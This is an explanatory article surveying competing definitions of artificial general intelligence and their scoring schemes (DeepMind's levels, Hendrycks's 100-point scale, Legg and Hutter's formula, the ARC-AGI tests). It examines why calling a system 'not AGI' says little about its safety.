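# Definitions of AGI, and what it means for safety to call a system "not AGI"

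## What the term AGI was coined to mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Its opposite is narrow AI, which is competent at one or a few tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Several companies say they intend to build AGI, and some government policies mention it, but people who use the term disagree about what would count. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers still dispute whether the term means anything coherent, while large companies and governments base important decisions on it.

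The disagreement starts to matter when someone uses the term to argue that a system is safe. For example, a company might sell an assistant that drafts contracts, writes software, plans deliveries and answers questions on nearly any subject. The company might tell its customers that the assistant is not AGI, because it has no self-awareness and does not direct its own activity, and that they therefore have little to fear from it. This is a not-AGI claim, meaning a claim that a system is safe because it falls short of AGI.

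Whether the first half of the claim is true depends on the definition of AGI. Under the definition in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the question is whether the assistant could stand in for people in almost any part of industry. Self-awareness has no bearing on that, so the company may well have built AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), expect an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and a reader who uses their definition would agree with the company that the assistant is not AGI. Two people could accept the same test results and still disagree. Neither definition settles whether the assistant could help someone break into a bank's computers.

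### From a paper on war to the name of a field

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote his paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of it concerns machines that would assemble goods molecule by molecule and copy themselves, and the arms race they might set off. Late in the paper, he discusses artificial intelligence as another route to the same danger and defines the kind he means. These systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", they acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and people can use them in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not imitate the brain, be "conscious", or have any other competence that their work doesn't require. The important point for Gubrud was that they could replace humans in tasks ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle.

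His argument about war explains the emphasis. Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. People make mistakes and need rest, and some resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers had already replaced brains in many jobs, but nobody had a general replacement for the brain. A state that got one could fully automate its military production and forces and order them into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud also discusses the worry that machines might escape human control, but the arms race he feared doesn't depend on it. In that scenario, the machines do exactly what their owners tell them, and they don't need self-awareness or goals of their own.

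Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who spread the phrase, had not heard of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recounts that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on attempts to build broadly capable machines, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel accepted without much enthusiasm. For a while the working title combined both names: Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists his chapter as forthcoming in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

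Gubrud used the term to describe something a state might acquire, whereas Goertzel wanted a name for a research programme at a time when most of the field worked on narrow AI. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he acknowledged that a main aim was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's work. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda drew researchers who had kept such ambitions quiet for fear of their reputations, and a yearly conference followed from 2008. Goertzel kept these meetings neutral about method, so the term became associated with a goal and a group of people rather than a particular design.

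In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin who was working in AI at the time but outside the group, calls the term "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else, whose more limited aims looked frivolous. Bryson (2020), in *When I (was ?) build(ing) AGI*, repeats her earlier remark that "strong AI", "cognitive science" and "AGI" were all ways of telling colleagues "You guys have screwed up; we’re moving forward". She says she talked this way too. In 1993 she had joined Cog, a humanoid robot project at MIT that she says would now be called AGI.

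The 2007 book gives Bryson's reading some support. Goertzel and Pennachin open it with a quotation from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about "collections of dumb specialists", and their preface refers to "run-of-the-mill" AI research. But Goertzel dropped "Real AI" because narrow AI is real too, though he may still have had a low opinion of it and only wanted a more polite name. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives Scientific American a milder account, in which the term expressed frustration with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue and a wish to return to the field's original goal. Part of Bryson's complaint is factual and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Some of the supposedly limited work, including work on games, later helped advance machine intelligence generally, so the line between narrow and general research was never as clear as the terms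 imply.

### Strong AI, superintelligence and transformative AI

"Strong AI" causes the most confusion because it has two uses. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 as a name for a claim he wanted to argue against, that a computer running the right program really has a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching symbols and gives sensible Chinese replies without understanding any of them. Searle assumes the performance is flawless and questions whether it involves any understanding, so a machine that could do every job people do would not answer his objection.

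The futurist Ray Kurzweil, however, used "strong AI" to mean roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. Goertzel avoided the term partly because of Searle's meaning and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to people who had built, for instance, a very strong chess player. Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* distinguishes strong and weak AI, which differ over whether machine intelligence is in principle identical to human intelligence, from general and narrow AI, which differ in breadth. A developer who says that a product is not AGI because it isn't conscious is denying that it is strong AI in Searle's sense, which leaves open how broad its abilities are.

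Superintelligence is ability well beyond that of the best humans at practically all intellectual work. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that tests AI models, treats it as something that AGI development could lead to. The step may be short, since Gubrud thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would need no rest and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. Still, evidence that a system is far from superintelligent does not show that it is below the human level, and some writers don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, uses "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI" as names for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. Under that definition,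 a developer could build a machine equal to a good engineer, a good lawyer and a good doctor and truthfully call it "not AGI".

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. METR describes it as AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Such a system need not be general, since one that could only speed up scientific research might have effects that large. Generality is also not sufficient, because a fully general system would not change society if its owners kept it switched off.

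### Models, weights and agents

The designs in the 2007 book include logic engines, evolved circuits and methods for searching through possible programs. Today's argument is mostly about large language models, and it uses a few technical terms that can be explained with one example. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find three hotels near a conference hall in Lyon, each under 150 euros a night with free cancellation, and to put them in a table.

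The chatbot is built around a model, a neural network that is in effect a very large formula. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this to build the reply. The formula may have hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which a program sets during training. The program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

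Then the developer stops training and releases the model. From that point the weights usually stay fixed while the system is in use, and the common term for this is frozen weights. The hotel request passes through them and leaves them exactly as they were. (The behaviour is another matter. The output depends on the input as well as on the weights, so ten pages of notes placed in front of the request can change the answer a good deal.)

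On its own, the model can only produce text, and it may recommend a hotel that closed years ago. So the developer adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model (called a harness in benchmark testing). The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of permitted commands, such as opening a web page. When the model outputs one of these commands, the scaffold carries it out in a browser, adds the page's text to the input and calls the model again. It can also save notes to a file and add them to the input the next day. After thirty or forty rounds, the table is ready. The model's weights have not changed, but the model and scaffold together make up an agent, which is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

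A developer can truthfully say that the bare model cannot act on the web and retains nothing between conversations. Both statements can become false of the whole system once someone, possibly a customer, writes a modest amount of scaffold code. Anyone who says that "the system" is not AGI therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with everything its users may attach to it.

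### What a system can do and what kind of thing it is

The difference between the two readers of the company's claim comes up again with nearly every definition of AGI. Some definitions concern ability, or what a system can do. Others concern kind, or what sort of thing the system is: whether it understands itself, governs itself, has thoughts or experiences. Gubrud's is mainly about ability, but its condition about the brain's complexity and speed describes the machinery. *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss's chapter in the 2007 book, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, who led a later attempt to grade AI systems, told Scientific American that she and her colleagues deliberately looked at what an AI can do and set aside how it does it.

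The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's book lists self-understanding and self-control alongside the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they go further and describe a program "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". But a few pages later they list five things an AGI should have, and all five are abilities, such as solving problems without restriction to one domain and getting better at new types of problem with experience. Self-understanding is not on the list. They also agree with Alan Turing that intelligence is defined by behaviour and not by "mystical qualities", so it is hard to tell how seriously they meant the worries and feelings.

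Pennachin and Goertzel applied the criterion of kind at least once, to Soar, Allen Newell's long-running project to build a unified model of human thinking. In 2007 they criticized Soar because its makers had not given it real autonomy or self-understanding, which left it "a disembodied problem-solving tool". Some architecture proposals, which specify a system's parts and what it should be unable to do, now present the same absences as safety features.

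Claims about ability and claims about kind also call for different evidence. A tester can check an ability by setting tasks and counting successes, though a failure may be caused by the scaffold and disappear with a better one. To check a claim about kind, someone has to inspect the design or infer the system's inner nature from its behaviour, and researchers have no agreed test for experience. Several of the terms used could refer to either ability or kind. "Self-understanding" might mean an inner life, or only the ability to work out that one is a language model with a browser and is being tested. OpenAI's charter also mixes the two, combining "highly autonomous" with a condition about economically valuable work. Harm depends fairly directly on ability: to break into a bank's computers, a system must be able to find and exploit a flaw in them. Whether it would also need to understand itself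 is a separate factual question, and a developer who offers the lack of self-understanding as a reason for trust has to answer it.

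## Definitions that compare a system with human performance

Most definitions of AGI by ability call a system AGI if it does at least as well as people on some set of tasks. To turn such a definition into a procedure, someone has to choose the tasks and the people, decide how to combine the results, and set a pass mark. Researchers at Google DeepMind and a large group around Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have both tried to do this, and they made different choices at nearly every step.

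### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024; first version November 2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade a system on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Generality has only two classes, narrow and general. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

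Performance runs from level 0, which means no AI, to level 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the thresholds for general systems. Emerging (level 1) is below Competent (level 2), which requires a system to perform at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Expert (level 3) requires the 90th percentile and Virtuoso (level 4) the 99th. A Superhuman system (level 5) must outperform every human. A later version of the paper renames level 4 "Exceptional".

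To grade the office assistant that drafts contracts, writes software and plans deliveries, an evaluator would compare its work with that of people who do the same tasks, across a wide range of tasks, and find the highest level it reaches on most of them. That level places the system in a grid with a column for narrow systems and another for general ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column, while the AI systems of 2024 reached at most "Emerging AGI" in the general column. Because that grade includes "AGI" in its name, the seller of an Emerging system could reasonably say either that it had built AGI or that its system was still well short of human level.

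Morris and colleagues borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars, where engineers grade automation in steps. They grade performance in six levels but generality in only two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks. The extra levels might be useful for the office assistant, which does far more than a Go program but may still fail at many things an office worker does. With only two levels, an evaluator has to overstate or understate its generality.

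Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance without considering how it works, so its grade doesn't depend on whether it understands its work or has experiences. They grade autonomy on a separate scale.

The levels do not specify which tasks an evaluator should set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), by another DeepMind team that included Morris and Shane Legg, is an attempt to do so. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, the evaluator sets a range of tasks that the developer has not seen and an outside party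 has checked. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the evaluator calculates what percentage of them the system beats.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but even then Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They don't name a profile at which a system becomes AGI.

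Burnell and colleagues have so far drawn such profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the tests do not exist. The largest gaps are in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to fill them. The profile also leaves out a system's "propensities", or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues expect propensities to affect safety significantly, so someone deciding whether to trust a system would need more than its ten percentiles.

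### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one standard version of the theory, of which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones before defining their own ten.

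Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they set no fixed exam. They leave graders to use the best tests available and accept that two graders may arrive at somewhat different totals. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%, and only that score counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' own grading gave the following results.

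| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; working out unstated rules from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of the auditory part, most of the visual, half of the cross-modal |
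| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All four marks for avoiding invented facts; two of six for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning; half of perception; a third of generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm, musical judgement; a third of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten tests, including reaction time |
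| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. The zero is for retaining new information. A grader might ask the system for the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it yesterday, or for an address from earlier in the day. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three kinds of memory in this category, so GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came entirely from other categories.

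Because the ten abilities have equal weight, the total score is their average. GPT-5 earned 90% of the marks for knowledge, 100% for mathematics, 0% for storage and so on, which gives a mean of 57%. A system can have a high average despite a zero in one ability. With full marks in nine abilities and none in storage, it would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% in all ten. The evenly capable system might be like a slightly unreliable colleague, while users of the other would have to explain the job again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing the individual scores along with the total.

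Using the lowest component as the score wouldn't help much, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero and the score wouldn't show a real improvement in reasoning and mathematics. Averaging doesn't affect whether a system formally counts as AGI, since 100% requires full marks on every component. But it can mislead people who read a lower score as a distance and take 57% to mean a little over halfway to AGI. The scoring doesn't measure how hard the other 43 points are to get. A single advance in memory might add several of them at once, or that advance might take many years.

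The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill and half to the average of the cognitive abilities. Under that formula, a chatbot with perfect cognitive scores and no body could score at most 0.5.

A less obvious difference between definitions is whether they count workarounds for missing memory. Someone can compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a huge amount of text in front of each request, or by having the scaffold save notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind measure how well a system keeps track of information over time and deliberately ignore how it does so. A model with a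 good note-taking scaffold might therefore score reasonably well on memory under Burnell's definition and close to zero under Hendrycks's. This difference matters if the model's developer also presents the missing memory as a safety feature.

The two scores are now dated, and the project page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues had no figures for newer models in August 2026, when it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because hallucination and continual learning were both unsolved problems. But they saw reason for concern before a system reached that score. They say that strategically important systems can arrive before or after AGI, and their list includes one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a cyber campaign against a power grid.

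### The claim that human-level AI already exists

About four months after Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 57%, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a *Nature* comment, arguing that current AI systems already have general intelligence. The four, who work across philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which they explain requires both breadth across domains and strong performance within them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them at length.

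Chen and colleagues give no scoring criteria because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They hold that people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is good at arithmetic. They argue that we judge other people's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. They conclude that refusing to credit the models is a double standard.

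Part of the disagreement with Hendrycks is about how to treat a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability, so a system with no long-term storage doesn't qualify. Chen and colleagues require *almost* all tasks, and they compare the machine with what we demand of an individual person. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, likens language models to people with neurological deficits, including the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and doesn't think such people lack general intelligence. That seems right about people. A woman who can no longer form new memories is still intelligent, but she would fail the Hendrycks test. However, an employer might not be able to give her the same job as before, and someone who cares about what a system can do in practice may have good reason to keep memory on the list of required abilities.

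In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the comment on other grounds. He argues first that its definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also says the definition is too broad to prove that a machine is really intelligent, because mere mimicry would satisfy it. Defining gold as a yellowish metal would similarly fail to prove that a find isn't pyrite. Finally, he thinks that skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but is not its essence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

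Feser adds that we already know computers lack this, because their designers built them to imitate it. He compares computers to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller, who can't produce real magic by sleight of hand, however convincing they become. Following Searle, he argues that a program handles symbols without grasping their meaning, and that more training data only improves the imitation.

The sentence Feser quotes is circular, but this is easy to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues list their tasks individually, and a grader can mark an answer about a glass bottle falling on concrete without a theory of what counts as cognitive. The argument from mimicry is more fundamental. It concerns the kind of process a system uses, so Feser would not change his mind if a system passed every test in DeepMind's protocol. Chen and colleagues probably would not change theirs on learning how the system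 works, since they believe that different machinery can produce intelligence. The stage-magic comparison persuades only readers who already agree that computation is the wrong sort of method, which is the point in dispute.

Others object more modestly that the way a system came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. Tim Maudlin, in the discussion at Daily Nous, points out that an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence. He also says that a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that the shop is full of good imitations. This caution seems reasonable. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, goes further. He argues that statistical prediction of text already sufficiently explains what language models do, whereas nobody has a complete explanation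 of human thought, and he asks for evidence that the known mechanism *cannot* fully account for a system's behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, and humans might not meet it either if neuroscience were complete.

Whether a machine's intelligence is real or simulated matters less for safety than the heated debate suggests. One commenter under Feser's post observes that computers able to do any human job, or to develop technologies that could wipe out humanity, would have massive consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent. Feser answers "no", as do Hendrycks and colleagues, but only the second answer gives a customer any information about which tasks the machine fails at.

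### Which humans, which tasks, with what help

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found a problem with the *Nature* definition. It describes AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling their bodies, yet Chen and colleagues accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for saying that general intelligence needs a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* comment, points out a related slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". An alien that communicates only by radio might well be intelligent, as Chen and colleagues say, even if it can't do nearly everything a human can. Their definition needs a list of tasks, and whether a system counts as AGI depends on which tasks are on it.

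Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but explain that full marks represent someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, which takes more than a college degree. Chen and colleagues use an ordinary individual.

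Suppose that a thousand adults with a secondary education draft a contract, and ten of them are contract lawyers. The office assistant beats the other 990 but loses to all ten lawyers. The same contract therefore places it at the 99th percentile of the whole sample, but below Competent on this task when it is compared only with skilled adults, who here are the lawyers.

Requiring human-level performance in every ability is a stricter standard than it appears. If the ten faculties in DeepMind's protocol were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. In either case, most people in the comparison group would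 not qualify as "human-level". This gives some support to the complaint about double standards, though an evaluator who wants to replace a whole workforce rather than one worker could reasonably set the bar there.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks that "human-level" cannot define anything as it stands, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. He proposes that any claim about generality should name four things: the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score it, and the resources allowed, such as time, computing power and calls to outside tools. In his notation, the generality of a system A is

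G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with tasks τ drawn from a distribution μ.

This is the average score Π over tasks that occur as often as μ specifies, when the system has a budget of B. A system that does everything perfectly within one session but fails whenever it needs to remember the day before would average 0.98 in a job where 2% of tasks need such memory, and 0.60 in one where 40% do. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without these details is undefined rather than false. Burnell and colleagues partly meet his requirement by specifying who is in the human sample and requiring the same conditions for people and machines.

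Even when a comparison with humans is fully specified, a single number may describe a machine badly. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike any person's. Giving a percentile for each ability can show such a pattern, which a single overall score can't show.

Tool use is probably the hardest test condition to settle. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and developers often don't disclose the parts. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then appears more intelligent when it gets a better harness, much as a person would with a calculator. If the system can go online, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the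 comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

There is no natural choice of test conditions for the humans either. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so an isolated individual is the wrong thing to compare a system with. A lawyer at work, for example, has colleagues, templates and a library. Definitions also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues keep it outside their ten faculties and report it separately, so a slow system with excellent answers loses points only under the first scheme. A company and its rival could test the same assistant and accurately report opposite results. The company could test it offline against senior lawyers in their own offices and find that it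 falls short of human level, while the rival could test it with web access against school-leavers working from memory and find that it exceeds human level.

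## Definitions by how well a system learns new tasks

The definitions from DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues give some credit for learning but mostly measure what a system can already do. A developer can improve those results by training on more kinds of task, but a customer would learn little from the improvement about how the office assistant would cope with accounting software released next month. Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles situations nobody prepared it for, or by how quickly it becomes good at something new. On that view, a list of things a system can't do today is weak support for a not-AGI claim, because the system might learn some of them within a week.

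### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, also co-wrote the broadest definition of this type. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced psychologists' definitions of human intelligence to one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Nobody tells the player whether the coins are biased, so doing well depends on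 learning.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, described by the probability it gives to each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
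- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short loop can print them, while a long random string has no short program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58.

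Suppose there were only three environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates, and in the third it follows a longer repeating pattern in which left is rewarded half the time. One agent always presses left. The other experiments until it finds the pattern, so it misses some rewards at the start.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward, always left | Reward, learner |
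|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Longer pattern | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agent that always presses left scores 0.250 + 0.063 + 0.016, or about 0.33. The learner scores 0.225 + 0.113 + 0.025, or about 0.36, so it is the more intelligent of the two.

That ranking depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A program that is short in one computer language may be longer in another. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine can add at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight. If the first environment took one bit less on another machine and the other two took one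 bit more, the weights would be 1/2, 1/16 and 1/64. The agent that always presses left would then score 0.54 and the learner 0.52, reversing their ranking although neither agent has changed. Someone could also design a machine with a one-bit command for a favourite game, which would give that game a weight of one half.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either. To be sure of finding the shortest program for an environment, one would have to run every shorter candidate and check its output, but some candidates never stop, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A researcher can keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing whether the latest is the shortest. This is roughly what Legg and Veness (2011) mean in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* when they call the measure "only asymptotically computable", and they accept that building a practical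 test from it is not straightforward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity may be a good guide when an agent has to guess which environment it is in, but it doesn't seem to follow that success in simple environments should count most towards intelligence. An office manager would weight environments by how often they come up at work, as Majumdar proposed. Legg and Hutter also set no score at which a machine becomes AGI, so nobody could use their formula to decide whether the assistant qualifies.

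### Skill-acquisition efficiency

An agent's universal intelligence score is the same whether it worked out a pattern itself or its designer built the pattern in. François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to separate the two cases in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalising is harder when a new task is less like anything the system has practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and play a card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues,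 2026) quotes and criticises Chollet's paper.

Chollet published the definition with a test that is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles limit the necessary priors by relying only on elementary ideas such as objects and symmetry, and they limit experience by giving only a few examples. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in a puzzle. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, up from 30 seconds in the first version.

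The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models trained only to predict text did badly on them, and that scores improved with models that reason at length before they answer. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

But the foundation doubts that such scores reflect learning on the spot. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. During one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained neither the codes nor the name of the test. This is a problem for the definition as well as the puzzles, because a tester can't measure how efficiently a system learns without knowing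 how much relevant practice it has had, and outsiders rarely know that about a commercial model.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games, of which the foundation has published 25. It is meant to test for AGI defined as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide across the grid, and discover ten moves later that the block opens a gate. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that cultural knowledge wouldn't help.

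Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

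The score for a level is the square of h/a, where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A system can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than people do, but it can't score more than 100% on a whole game. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes the first three in as many actions as people need and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would earn only 10%. A low score can mean that a system failed to solve the games or that it solved some of them but took many more actions than people do.

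The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after an April rescoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

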